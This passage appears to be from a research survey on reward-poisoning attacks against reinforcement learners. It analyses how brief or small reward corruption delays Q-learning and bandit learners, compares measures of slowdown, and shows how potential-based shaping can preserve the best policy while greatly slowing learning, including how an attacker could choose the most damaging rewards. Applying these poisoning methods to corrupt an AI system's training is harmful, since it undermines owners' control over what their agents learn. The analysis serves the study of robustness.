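If the attacker in the two-option example stops after the first 116 tries of each option, the false rewards make up a shrinking share of each average. The learner needs 269 tries of each to reach 1% error, 2.3 times the original number.

A brief attack can delay learning for much longer than the attack lasts if the agent updates its estimates using other estimates, as Q-learning does. Imagine a single state with two actions and γ = 0.9. Stopping ends the episode with a reward of 0.5. Waiting gives no reward and leaves the agent in the same state, so its true value is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Suppose false rewards push the estimate for waiting up to 1 by its tenth update, and then the attacker leaves. Waiting now has the higher estimate, so each update moves that estimate only part of the way toward 0.9 times itself, and the error fades slowly. If the step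 size at the nth update is 1/n, the estimate doesn't fall to 0.5 until roughly the 10,700th update. With 1/n^0.77, it gets there by about the 180th. Both schedules meet the conditions for convergence, so they have the same asymptotic guarantee.

Even-Dar and Mansour (2003) prove a general version of this contrast in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*. The time to converge can grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ) when step sizes are 1/n, but it grows only polynomially when they are 1/n^ω, for ω strictly between 1/2 and 1.

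Uneven exploration makes the problem worse. In *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, Szepesvari shows that, under the 1/n schedule and when γ is high, the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^(R(1−γ)), up to a constant. R is the frequency of the least-tried state-action pair divided by that of the most-tried one. At γ = 0.9 with perfectly even exploration, halving this bound takes 1,024 times as many steps. If the least-tried pair comes up half as often as the most-tried one, halving it takes about a million times as many. These figures come from an upper bound on the error, so actual learning may be faster, but they suggest that an attacker could slow learning a lot by making the agent's exploration uneven.

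A learner that stops exploring may never recover from a brief attack. Lykouris and colleagues point out that tampering with only the first O(log T) steps can make active arm elimination permanently drop the best option. The same attack would only delay a Q-learning agent that keeps trying every option. One repair is to restart the elimination at intervals that double in length. According to *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019), this keeps the extra loss roughly proportional to the length of the corrupted opening.

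### What a certificate about the limit promises

The guarantee from Zhang and colleagues is asymptotic. It describes where learning ends up but puts no bound on N, the step after which the agent is safe. N is finite with probability 1 but can differ from run to run. A finite-time guarantee would instead bound the agent's error after a given number of steps, with a given chance that the bound fails.

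So if the owner knows that Δ is below Δ₁, they can be sure the agent will settle on the best policy, provided that training goes on long enough, the agent never stops exploring, and the attacker never exceeds the limit. But the certificate doesn't tell the owner whether a million steps is long enough, and it doesn't bound the reward lost along the way.

The proof can be taken further than Zhang and colleagues take it. The two imaginary agents enclose the real one from the first step, so a finite-time bound for ordinary Q-learning can be applied to them. The real agent ranks its actions correctly once both imaginary agents are within τ of their final values, where

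τ = (smallest action gap / 2) × (1 − Δ/Δ₁)

Ignoring logarithms, the main term of Even-Dar and Mansour's bound, as Zhang and colleagues quote it, grows as 1/τ². The sufficient number of steps therefore grows by a factor of 1/(1 − Δ/Δ₁)², as in the two-option example. The bound also rises with at least the fourth power of L, the number of steps the agent needs to try every action in every state. L can be exponential in the number of states, and the corridor example shows that an attacker below the threshold can increase the time the agent needs to reach part of the task. The resulting bound may be far too large to be useful in practice.

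Other certificates are weaker because they only rule out a particular target policy. *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers an attacker who must keep all rewards within a fixed range. Such an attacker may be unable to enforce the target policy by changing rewards alone, even with complete knowledge of the task. The test for attackable tasks by Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also covers only one target policy, so an agent that is safe from that policy may still settle on another bad one.

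Some learners built to tolerate corruption have finite-time guarantees under attack. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, Maity and Mitra (2025) modify Q-learning to withstand an attacker who replaces a random share ε of the rewards with arbitrary values. After T samples, the error in the agent's values is, with high probability, at most on the order of 1/√T + √ε, and they prove that no method can avoid an error on the order of √ε. An owner who knows the constants in such a bound can calculate how many samples are enough to rank the actions correctly, provided that the √ε term alone is less than half the smallest action gap.

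## How can the slowdown of a learner be measured?

There is no standard measure of how much an attack slows a learner. In recent work on reward poisoning, for example, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues plot the total change the attacker has made to the rewards and the distance between the learner's neural network and one that follows the target policy. These curves show how quickly the attack works, but not how much it delays the learner in reaching a good policy.

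Researchers in neighboring fields measure learning speed for other reasons. In transfer learning, they train an agent on one task to help it learn another, and measure how much time this saves. Bandit theorists study tasks with a single state and several options, like the two-option example above, and ask how much worse the learner does when its rewards are corrupted. Measures from both fields can also describe a deliberate delay, although most were not designed for that.

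### Time to a threshold

The most direct measure is the time an agent takes to reach a chosen level of performance. *Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (2023) writes it as

min { t : h(t) ≥ τ }

where h(t) is the agent's estimated performance after t steps of training and τ is the threshold. The slowdown factor is this time under attack divided by the time without it.

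In the two-option example, performance is the chance of picking the better option, and the threshold was 99%. An attacker who shifts every reward by 0.08 raises the number of tries of each option from 116 to 2,879, a slowdown factor of 25. Under this attack the factor is the same for any threshold, because the allowed error affects both numbers equally. That is no longer true if the attacker stops after the first 116 tries of each option:

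| Allowed error | Tries of each option, no attack | Tries, brief attack | Slowdown factor | Extra tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58 | 201 | 3.5 | 143 |
| 1% | 116 | 269 | 2.3 | 153 |
| One in a million | 346 | 515 | 1.5 | 169 |

The brief attack adds roughly the same number of tries whatever the threshold, so the ratio of learning time with the attack to learning time without it shrinks as the learner's task gets longer. For an attack like this, the difference between the two times is more informative than their ratio.

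The choice of threshold is usually a matter of judgment. *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, notes that time to threshold can measure different abilities depending on how close the threshold is to the best possible performance. *Visual Transfer between Atari Games using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says that no standard score defines its task as solved, and uses 400. An agent trained from scratch reached that score after 435 epochs (rounds of training). Two kinds of transfer cut this to 357 and 319, but two others unintentionally raised it to 746 and 872, slowdown factors of 1.7 and 2.0.

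The formula also uses the first time the agent reaches the threshold, which may be luck. *Contextual Pre-planning* tests the agent on 50 episodes after every 1% of training. Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 80% and an agent's true success rate stays at 70%. The agent has an 8% chance of scoring 80% or more in any one test, and a 56% chance of doing so at least once in ten tests. Requiring several good tests in a row would make such false crossings rarer.

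Some runs never reach the threshold before training ends, so we know only that their time to reach it is longer than the training. Leaving these runs out of the average would make a strong attack look mild, since the runs it hurt most would be missing. It is safer to report the share of runs that reached the threshold, along with the median time if more than half did.

Finally, any measure of slowdown has to specify when timing starts. Transfer learning has the same problem, and *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) describes two conventions. One ignores the time spent on earlier tasks, and the other adds it to the learning curve. If an owner discovers an attack, discards the agent and trains a new one with clean rewards, the second run will show no slowdown. The time spent on the first run should still count toward the delay, because the owner has lost all of it.

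### Average reward over training

We can also measure slowdown using the whole learning curve rather than a single threshold crossing. The area under the curve divided by the length of training is the average reward over training. *Grounding Language for Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports this average, the average over the first 50,000 steps, and the average over 50,000 steps after convergence. It takes all three measures from Taylor and Stone's survey, *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2009), and treats the first two mainly as measures of speed and the third as a measure of final performance.

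The area can be computed for every run without choosing a threshold, but it depends heavily on the run's length. In one version of the two-option example, the options pay 1 with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If the learner alternates between them for as long as the earlier calculation requires and then keeps to the one it prefers, over 10,000 rounds it earns 0.598 per round without the attack and 0.542 with it, a loss of 9%. (These figures ignore the 1% of runs in which it prefers the wrong option.) Over 100,000 rounds, the loss is under 1%, although the slowdown factor is 25 in both cases.

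The area also does not distinguish a delay from a bad final policy. Over 10,000 rounds, the slowed learner earns an average of 0.542 per round and is choosing correctly by the end. A learner that explores for only 232 rounds, and from then on picks the worse option 28% of the time without ever improving, earns the same average.

Area under the learning curve and time to threshold can rank the speed of two runs differently. In the Atari experiments, the agent that reached the threshold after 319 epochs collected a total reward of 65,376, while the one that took 357 epochs collected 74,932. The two harmful kinds of transfer roughly doubled the time to threshold but cut the total reward to a little over a third.

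Readers also need to check what a reported ratio compares. *Visual Transfer between Atari Games* uses "transfer ratio" for the ratio of total rewards, while *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses it for the ratio of final performances. An attack that only delays learning lowers the first ratio but leaves the second at 1, however long the delay.

All of these measures have to use the true reward, not the one the agent records. When the slowed learner in the two-option example settles on the better option, its average true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but if the attack continues, the recorded average rises only to 0.52.

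A simpler alternative is the score after a fixed number of episodes, which *Expert-Free Online Transfer Learning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses as one of its measures. According to the thesis, its method should help later than one that advises the agent on its actions, so an early score could miss the benefit. An early score under attack also misses any later recovery.

### Sample complexity under contamination

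The numbers of tries in the two-option example are sample complexities. A sample complexity is the number of observations needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. The attacker in that example slightly changes every reward. Statisticians more often study contamination, in which other values replace a random share ε of the rewards, as in Maity and Mitra's model.

Altschuler, Brunel and Malek (2018), in *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits*, ask how many tries a learner needs to find the option with the highest median reward under contamination. They use the median because, as in Maity and Mitra's example, a few huge false rewards can swamp the average. Even the median is uncertain, and more data does not remove the uncertainty. If contamination can shift the apparent medians of the two options by U₁ and U₂, what matters is the effective gap:

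effective gap = true gap − (U₁ + U₂)

The number of tries needed grows as the inverse square of the effective gap. Altschuler and colleagues prove this with an algorithm and a lower bound that match up to a logarithmic factor. If the effective gap is zero or negative, no amount of data is guaranteed to be enough.

A variation on the two-option example shows how abruptly a delay can turn into a permanent failure. Let the worse option's rewards be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the better option's between 0.2 and 1.2. The medians are 0.2 apart, and by Altschuler and colleagues' formula contamination can shift each by ε/(2(1 − ε)). If the number of tries follows the inverse-square rule exactly, the slowdown factor is 1.8 at ε = 5%, about 5 at 10% and about 72 at 15%. At ε = 1/6, the attacker can replace a sixth of the worse option's rewards with values between 1 and 1.2, and a sixth of the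 better option's with values between 0 and 0.2. Both options' rewards are then spread evenly between 0 and 1.2, and nothing in the data distinguishes them. (The formal lower bound covers only ε below 1/15, so the factors at 10% and 15% are extrapolations.)

This attacker cannot choose which rewards to replace, but Altschuler and colleagues also consider a "malicious" attacker who can. Such an attacker could, for example, replace mostly high rewards from the better option. In the same example, at ε = 10%, a malicious attacker makes the options indistinguishable, while the weaker attacker causes a fivefold delay. An attacker who sees all past and future rewards but can't choose which to replace is no stronger than one who fixes the false rewards in advance.

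Mukherjee, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination*, return to averages, but discard the highest and lowest rewards first. They assume that honest rewards are rarely far from their mean. The unavoidable uncertainty is then on the order of σε√log(1/ε), where σ measures the spread of the rewards, and the number of tries again grows with the inverse square of the remaining gap. They also plot the average number of tries against ε in a simulation with four options, which is in effect a slowdown curve, though they do not present it as one.

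Their upper bound on the number of tries is less useful for measuring the slowdown, because it includes a term, 8K/ε² for K options, that grows as the contamination ε shrinks. With four options, the term rises from 3,200 to 320,000 (times a factor that depends on the allowed error) as ε falls from 10% to 1%. The term reflects how many rewards their method needs before its guarantee applies, so it doesn't measure the effect of the attack.

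Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2018), in *Best of both worlds*, fix the number of rounds n and bound the chance that the learner names the wrong option at the end. This suits a learner with a deadline. For one that picks among K options at random in every round, they prove that this chance is at most

K · exp(−3n · gap² / (28K))

With two options, the bound falls to 1% after about 2,470 rounds if the gap is 0.2, and after about 61,800 if it is 0.04. Both numbers are about ten times those in the earlier example because the constants are loose, but their ratio is still 25. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues define the best option by the rewards the learner receives, including any corruption. If an attacker makes the worse option look better over the whole run, a learner that picks it counts as correct.

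### Regret and total corruption

Regret measures what the learner loses while it is still learning, which sample complexity ignores. A learner that alternates between the two options loses 0.2 on every second round, or 0.1 per round on average. Its regret is therefore about 23 over the 232 rounds it needs without the attack, and about 576 over the 5,758 rounds it needs under attack. Because the loss per round is the same in both cases, the attack increases regret and learning time by the same factor of about 25.

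Lykouris and colleagues relate regret to the total amount of corruption,

C = Σₜ maxₐ |rᵗ(a) − r̄ᵗ(a)|

where r̄ᵗ(a) is the reward option a would have given in round t and rᵗ(a) is the reward after tampering. The sum takes the largest change in each round, even if the learner doesn't try that option, because the attacker has to act before seeing which one the learner picks. In the two-option example, C is 0.08 × 5,758, or about 461.

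Their main definition of regret uses the corrupted rewards, in which the gap is only 0.04. By that definition, the slowed learner's regret is 115, five times the unattacked figure. Measured in true rewards, it is 576. They note that the two versions can differ by at most C, and here the difference is exactly C.

When loss is measured in true rewards, some loss proportional to C is unavoidable. Lykouris and colleagues give the example of two options whose average rewards differ by 1. If an attacker makes them look identical for the first C rounds, the learner can only guess, so it loses C/2. This attack only slows learning, since the learner can find the better option as soon as the attacker stops, though the paper uses it only to show that the loss must grow in proportion to C.

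Their other lower bound is less obvious, and it holds even for regret measured in corrupted rewards. It applies to any learner whose expected regret on every uncorrupted two-option task is at most c·log(T)/Δ, where T is the number of rounds, Δ is the gap between the options' mean rewards and c is a constant. Each try of the worse option adds Δ to the expected regret, so such a learner tries it at most c·log(T)/Δ² times in expectation.

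The proof divides the rounds into blocks, each twice as long as all the rounds before it, so that a block starting at round C ends at round 3C. The number of blocks and the limit on the number of tries both grow with log T, so some block contains, on average, no more than a constant number of tries of the apparently worse option, however long the block is. The attacker picks that block and, in the C rounds before it, makes the best option look worse than the other by Δ, when it is really better by Δ. The rewards in the block's 2C rounds are uncorrupted, but with a probability that doesn't depend on T, the learner tries the best option only a few times in the whole block. Measured in corrupted rewards, the learner may have gained up to 1.1ΔC during the attack by choosing the option that looked better, but it then loses about 1.9ΔC. The net loss is therefore proportional to C, and the harm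 continues for at least twice as long as the attack.

That probability may be extremely small. With Δ = 1/6 and an average of 20 tries in the block, the formula in the proof guarantees only ½ × (½)⁴⁰, less than one in a trillion. The real probability may be much higher, because the proof assumes the least favorable results for the attacker. But the theorem shows only that early corruption can cause a long delay.

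The theorem concerns the regret of individual runs. Bounds on average regret can grow more slowly with C, because lucky runs offset unlucky ones. Zhao and Tan (2026), in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits*, study tasks in which a list of features describes each option. They cite earlier bounds that grow with √C, and construct tasks in which every learner's regret is at least on the order of √(C/Δ) or √T, whichever is smaller. A bound that grows with √C can't hold for regret measured in true rewards, because an attacker can cause regret of C/2 by making two options look identical. It must therefore apply to regret measured in the rewards as the learner receives them.

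Total corruption, C, also poorly predicts the loss from attacks that change every reward slightly. If the attacker in the two-option example continues for a million rounds, C reaches 80,000, but the learner settled on the better option long before and has lost only 576. Regret bounds proportional to C, such as those for corruption-robust algorithms, allow a far larger loss.

### Telling a delay from a permanent error

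Regret measured at a single round does not show whether a learner is slow or permanently wrong. By round 5,758, the slowed learner and a learner that chooses at random forever both have a regret of 576. By round 57,580, the slowed learner's regret is still 576, while the random learner's has grown to 5,758.

The growth of regret over time distinguishes a delayed learner from one taught a bad policy. If regret divided by the number of rounds tends to zero, the learner is making the best choice in almost every round. If it settles at a positive constant, the learner keeps losing reward at that rate. One can double the length of the run and check whether regret roughly doubles too. If the learner was only delayed and the delay has ended, regret should barely change.

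This test can give a false alarm if the learner explores forever. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 picks the worse of the two options 5% of the time even after learning which is better. This loses 0.01 per round, which adds up to about 576 by round 57,580 without any attack. The test should therefore compare against the regret of an unattacked learner or the agent's performance when it takes no random actions. The test can also miss a delay that isn't over yet, because until the slowed learner starts to favor the better option, its regret grows linearly, like that of a learner that will never improve.

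### Effective sample size

A delay can sometimes be estimated before training starts. For a model trained by gradient descent, the condition number of the loss (the ratio of its largest to its smallest curvature) gives some indication of how slow training will be. For corrupted data, the corresponding quantity is the effective sample size, the number of clean observations that would be as useful as the corrupted ones.

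In *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015), van Rooyen and Williamson describe corruption as a random process that turns each clean observation into a corrupted one. They measure it by a coefficient α between 0 and 1. Each clean value has a probability distribution over the corrupted values it can turn into, and α is the largest distance between any two of these distributions. The coefficient is 1 if the corruption can be undone perfectly and 0 if the corrupted data carry no information about the clean data.

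Their result builds on Le Cam's method, a standard way to prove that learning requires a certain amount of data. It involves choosing two possible worlds that require different decisions and showing that n observations are too few to tell them apart reliably. By their result, if this method proves that no learner can get its error below f(n) with n clean observations, then no learner can get below f(αn) with n corrupted ones. In these lower bounds, n corrupted observations are at most as useful as αn clean ones.

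For labels with two possible values, α = |1 − σ₀ − σ₁|, where σ₀ and σ₁ are the probabilities that the corruption flips each value. (Without the absolute value, this is Youden's index from medical statistics.) If the corruption flips 20% of each value, α is 0.6. A thousand corrupted labels are then worth at most 600 clean ones, and matching a thousand clean labels takes at least 1,667 corrupted ones.

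The actual slowdown can be greater. Suppose that an attacker flips 20% of the all-or-nothing rewards in the two-option example, whichever option they come from. The probabilities of a reward move from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.56 and 0.44, so the gap shrinks from 0.2 to 0.12 and the required number of tries rises from 116 to 320. Each corrupted reward therefore provides only 0.36 times as much information as a clean one, which is a factor of α². Van Rooyen and Williamson's upper bound allows for a slowdown this large in the worst case, but they don't know whether the difference between their general bounds comes from the upper or the lower one. If the attacker instead deletes 40% of the rewards at random, α is again 0.6, but the effective sample size is 0.6n because the learner can use the remaining rewards.

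The result assumes that observations are independent, come from the same distribution, and take only finitely many values. The first two conditions fail for a reinforcement learner because its choices affect what it observes next. The result also requires that the lower bound for clean data come from Le Cam's method or something similar, and that the corruption process be the same in both of the worlds being compared. An attacker who knows the right answer can easily violate this last condition.

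This last assumption matters a great deal for deliberate attacks. To shift the averages by 0.08 in the all-or-nothing example, the attacker can turn 13% of the better option's successes into failures and 13% of the worse option's failures into successes. Each of these processes has an α of 0.87, which suggests a slowdown factor of at least 1.15. The actual factor is 25, because the attacker uses the corruption to shrink the difference the learner is trying to find.

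α also doesn't show whether the learner ends up with the right policy. If the attacker flips 80% of the labels instead of 20%, α is still 0.6 and the data contain just as much information, but a learner that trusts the labels will learn the opposite of the truth.

The table compares the measures. "Known optimum" means that computing the measure requires knowing the best option or its value.

| Measure | Formula | Needs a known optimum? | Separates a delay from a wrong final policy? |
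|---|---|---|---|
| Time to threshold | min { t : h(t) ≥ τ } | No, but the threshold must be reachable | Only if the run reaches a threshold that the wrong policy can't |
| Slowdown factor | Time to threshold under attack ÷ time without attack | No | As for time to threshold |
| Average reward over training | Area under the true-reward curve ÷ length of run | No | No |
| Score at a fixed time | h(T) | No | No |
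| Sample complexity | Smallest n at which the chance of a wrong choice is at most δ | Yes | Yes: finite for a delay, infinite for a permanent error |
| Error after a fixed budget | Chance of a wrong choice after n rounds | Yes | Only by comparing several values of n |
| Regret | Σₜ (best average reward − average reward of the option chosen in round t) | Yes | Not as a total, but its growth over time can |
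| Effective sample size | At most αn | No, but the corruption probabilities must be known | No |

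## Which reward changes keep the best policy the same but make it slower to learn?

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to a task to guide the agent while it learns. One form of it never changes which policy is best, but it can change how long the agent takes to find that policy. Researchers developed this form to speed up learning, and nearly all the results below come from work with the same goal. Applying the failures and warnings from that work to attacks that slow learning is therefore an inference.

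### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards can easily teach the wrong behaviour. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen's 2016 lecture on the 1999 paper of the same name, cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point because each lap earned another bonus.

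The paper itself, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, by Ng, Harada and Russell, avoids this by giving each state s a number Φ(s), its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Riding towards the goal then earns a bonus, and riding back returns it. To see that this never changes the best policy, follow any policy from a state s₀ and add up the discounted extra rewards:

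[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next. The last term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, or is exactly zero if the episode ends in a state with potential 0. Every policy's value from s₀ therefore changes by −Φ(s₀), so the policies' ranking stays the same. For the same reason, the optimal value of each action becomes Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). This shift is equal for all actions in a state, so the action gaps don't change either.

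The condition on final states matters. If an attacker gives the dead end of the five-cell corridor a potential of 2 and every other cell a potential of 0, the learner gets a bonus of 1.8 for entering the dead end and no later penalty cancels it, which amounts to the steering attack described earlier.

Ng, Harada and Russell also show that the potential form is necessary if nothing is assumed about the task. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other change may then make a worse policy optimal. *Reward Shaping*, a set of course notes, points out that their proof allows any transition probabilities, and that a later result needs weaker assumptions. In a particular task, many other changes keep the best policy the same, including any change below the threshold Δ₁. So an attacker who doesn't know how the environment works has to use potentials to be sure of preserving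 the best policy, while one who does know has more choice.

### A potential is a starting belief

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents. One starts with a table Q₀ and receives the shaping rewards. The other never receives them, but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) in each entry. If both go through the same experiences, each entry changes by the same amount in both tables.

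The proof is by induction. Suppose the claim has held so far, and both agents now move from s to s′. The first agent's update contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because the shaping reward adds it. The second agent's update contains γΦ(s′) because its entries for s′ are higher by Φ(s′), and −Φ(s) because the update subtracts an old entry that is higher by Φ(s). The two updates are equal, so the claim holds after this step too.

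The tables still differ by Φ(s), but that difference is the same for every action in a state. Agents that choose by comparing actions, including greedy, ε-greedy and softmax agents, therefore behave identically in both cases. A misleading potential has the same effect as a misleading starting table, so an attacker who could edit the table once before training would not need to change any rewards.

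Wiewiora warns that a badly chosen potential can lead to poor learning, because an agent whose starting values are too low may need exponential time to find a goal.

### A corridor with the potential backwards

Suppose an attacker gives cells 2, 3 and 4 of the corridor potentials of 0, −1 and −2, so that the potential falls as the agent nears the goal. Cells 1 and 5 end the episode and have potential 0. With γ = 0.9, the rewards become:

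| Move | True reward | Shaping reward | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 (dead end) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 to 4 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 4 to 3 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 to 5 (goal) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose an agent with α = 1, ε = 0.1 and a table of zeros happens to walk straight to the goal in its first episode. Its entries for going right become −0.9 in cell 2, −0.8 in cell 3 and 3 in cell 4. At the start of the second episode, it compares −0.9 for going right with 0 for going left, and walks into the dead end. It has already found the goal, but only the entry for cell 4 reflects the goal's reward.

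From then on, the learner moves right from cell 2 only by a random step, one time in twenty. When it does, its entries for cell 3 are 0 for left and −0.8 for right, so it usually turns back. Turning back gives a reward of 1, so the entry for going left from cell 3 rises to 1.

This also begins to undo the attack. The next time the agent steps right from cell 2, the update gives −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0, which ties with going left because the agent has now seen the whole round trip, and the shaping rewards on a round trip cancel. After that it tries cell 3 half the time. Eventually a random step takes it from cell 3 to cell 4, and the entry for that step becomes −0.8 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.9, which is more than the 1 for turning back. One more step from cell 2 sets its entry to −0.9 + 0.9 × 1.9 = 0.81. The entries for going right are now 0.81, 1.9 and 3, which are the true values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 minus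 the potentials, and the agent goes right everywhere.

Averaged over all possible paths, the agent needs about 71 episodes under attack before its table favours going right in every cell, about 9 times as many as the 8 it needs without the attack. Even the lucky agent needs another 58 episodes on average after its first success, compared with 4 for an undisturbed agent.

The size of the potentials makes no difference here. Dividing them all by 250, so that no reward changes by more than 0.008, still leaves the average at 71. As with the earlier attacker who stayed below the corridor's threshold, a tiny bias is enough to slow learning while the agent has not found the goal.

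The size of the misleading potential matters more when the step size is small. Lim and DeJong show in *Towards Finite-Sample Convergence of Direct Reinforcement Learning* that after k updates with a constant step size α, an entry in the value table keeps a share (1 − α)ᵏ of its starting error, plus any errors passed on from the entries for later states. With α = 0.1, the share is 35% after ten updates and 0.5% after fifty. But an entry's starting error shrinks only when the agent tries that action, and the misleading potential discourages the agent from trying the actions whose entries most need correcting.

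### Goal rewards and step penalties

Designers commonly use one of two rewards to teach an agent to reach a goal quickly. One gives the agent 1 on arrival and 0 before, relying on the discount to favour short routes. The other gives it −1 for every step. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that this choice can decide whether the task is learnable in practice. According to the summary of this result in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022), an agent that starts with a table of zeros can need exponentially many steps with the goal reward, but needs on the order of |A||S|² with the step penalty.

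With only a goal reward, the agent wanders at random until it first finds the goal, as in the five-cell corridor. How long this takes depends on the layout. In a corridor where every wrong step sends the agent back to the start, reaching a goal twenty steps away takes about 2.1 million random steps on average. With the step penalty, the estimated value of each action drops below zero once the agent tries it, so the agent turns to actions it hasn't tried. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons describe a family of mazes with n states in which any method that starts without a map can need at least (n³ − n)/6 steps, or 1,330 for n = 20. Across all mazes, no such method has a worst-case step count that grows more slowly with n than that of Q-learning with zero initial values and a step penalty.

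The two schemes are the same task with different potentials. If every state except the goal has a potential of 1/γ, the goal reward becomes an equal penalty for every step: an ordinary step brings γ × (1/γ) − 1/γ = 1 − 1/γ, and the last step also brings 1 − 1/γ. By Wiewiora's result, an agent that receives this penalty and starts with value estimates of zero behaves like one that receives the goal reward and starts with every estimate at 1/γ, which is more than any action is really worth. This optimistic initialization makes the agent keep trying new actions, because its estimate for each action falls after it tries that action.

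An attacker could turn a penalty on every step into a reward that comes only at the goal. If the owner's penalty is 1 per step and γ = 0.95, shaping with a potential of −20 everywhere except the goal, where it is 0, cancels the penalty on every ordinary step and adds 20 to the last one. The agent then gets nothing until it reaches the goal, where it gets 19. The best policy stays the same, but the agent no longer has a per-step penalty pushing it to explore.

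The conversion assumes that an episode can end only at the goal. In the five-cell corridor, a penalty of 1 per step would make the dead end the best choice, because reaching it takes one step and reaching the goal takes three. *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) examines this kind of problem for robots that have to avoid staircases and steep slopes.

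The guarantee for the step penalty also covers only deterministic tasks, as Lim and DeJong point out. Their own experiments test starting values in a task with random outcomes, where the agent begins between two exits. One exit gives a reward of 10 but is hard to reach, because the agent has to pick one particular action at every step, and even that fails 20% of the time. The other gives a reward of 1, and any other action leads there almost without fail. Agents with low starting values soon settled on the poor exit and took extremely long to leave it, longer than an agent that moved at random. An agent with high starting values learned faster, and its advantage grew exponentially with the size of the task. All the agents faced the same rewards and had the same best policy. This is the clearest experimental evidence that bad starting values alone can cause a severe delay, although the experiment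 did not involve an attacker.

### Action gaps

Sowerby and colleagues compared a goal reward, a step penalty and a combination of the two on a chain of 60 states, with the agent starting at one end, the goal at the other, and γ = 0.95. The smallest action gaps were about 0.0024 for the goal reward, 0.0485 for the step penalty and 0.0509 for the combination. The agent learned slowest with the goal reward, which agrees with their advice to make the action gap large.

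The larger gap is probably not the reason in this case. The optimal values under the step penalty are 20 times those under the goal reward, minus 20, so the gap is larger only because the units are. Multiplying every reward by 20 doesn't change how an ε-greedy agent that starts from zero behaves, since all its value estimates are multiplied by 20 too. The subtraction of 20 does matter, because it changes how the starting values of zero compare with the optimal values. The chain also can't show exponential growth in learning time, because a randomly wandering agent reaches the goal in about 3,540 steps on average.

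Gaps matter more when they change relative to everything else, and in a task with many states a small gap can take longer to resolve even without noise. On the same chain, Sowerby and colleagues tested two reward functions that gave every state its own reward and had the same best policy. One was designed for fast learning. The other had a gap close to zero, and the agent did much worse with it. Rewarding every state is supposed to help learning, and an attacker's version like the second would look just as informative as the designer's.

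A bonus meant to help an agent learn can slow it down, even when the best policy stays the same. In one experiment, a fixed bonus at every third state, which cut the penalty there from 1 to 0.7, made the agent learn more slowly than it did with no bonus. Bonuses that rose towards the goal helped it learn faster.

Sowerby and colleagues drew about 10 million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, and found that only 5,000 of them, or 0.05%, had the intended best policy. A reward function picked at random would therefore almost always change the best policy. The researchers ran Q-learning for 10,000 steps on each of the 5,000 and counted the steps at which the agent's preferred action was the right one, a measure close to Zhang and colleagues' count of steps off target. The totals varied widely, so an attacker who knows the task could search the 5,000 for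 the one that slows learning most.

The standard rewards for this grid were already fairly good, so the designer had little to gain from optimizing them, at least here. The learner made 83,666 correct choices in 100,000 steps with the standard rewards and 88,364 with an optimized version, which is 29% fewer mistakes.

### When advice is misleading

A potential can mislead the agent without affecting how it explores. In *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2014) used the mountain car task, in which a weak car has to reverse up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. One of their potentials rewarded progress to the right, towards the goal. They call it "flawed by design" because the car has to go left first. The agent acted at random throughout learning. Every five episodes, they tested its current best policy, which scored −1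 per time step.

| | First 20 episodes | Last 20 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −784.7 | −185.1 |
| Rightward potential | −378.5 | −290.3 |

The flawed potential helped the agent reach a score of −400 sooner but made it take longer to reach −200. Because the agent's behaviour was fixed, the later slowdown must come from its estimates. In theory, the agents with and without shaping end with the same policy, but training stopped after 100 episodes, so the experiment doesn't show the shaped agent catching up.

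*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) tested deliberately wrong advice, starting with an existing method called dynamic potential-based advice. In this method, an adviser rewards certain actions, and the agent learns a potential from those rewards as it trains. The method's inventors believed that it couldn't change the best policy if the potential started at zero.

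Behboudian and colleagues found a mistake in the proof. The potential in this method depends on the action as well as the state, and it keeps changing. From time t onwards, the shaping rewards add up to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the potential at time t, not the original one. This sum differs between actions, so it can reverse their ranking. On a two-by-two grid, with an adviser who rewarded every move away from the goal, the agent never settled on the shortest route, even when it explored more. With a bad adviser, the method was therefore a steering attack, though it had been considered a harmless aid.

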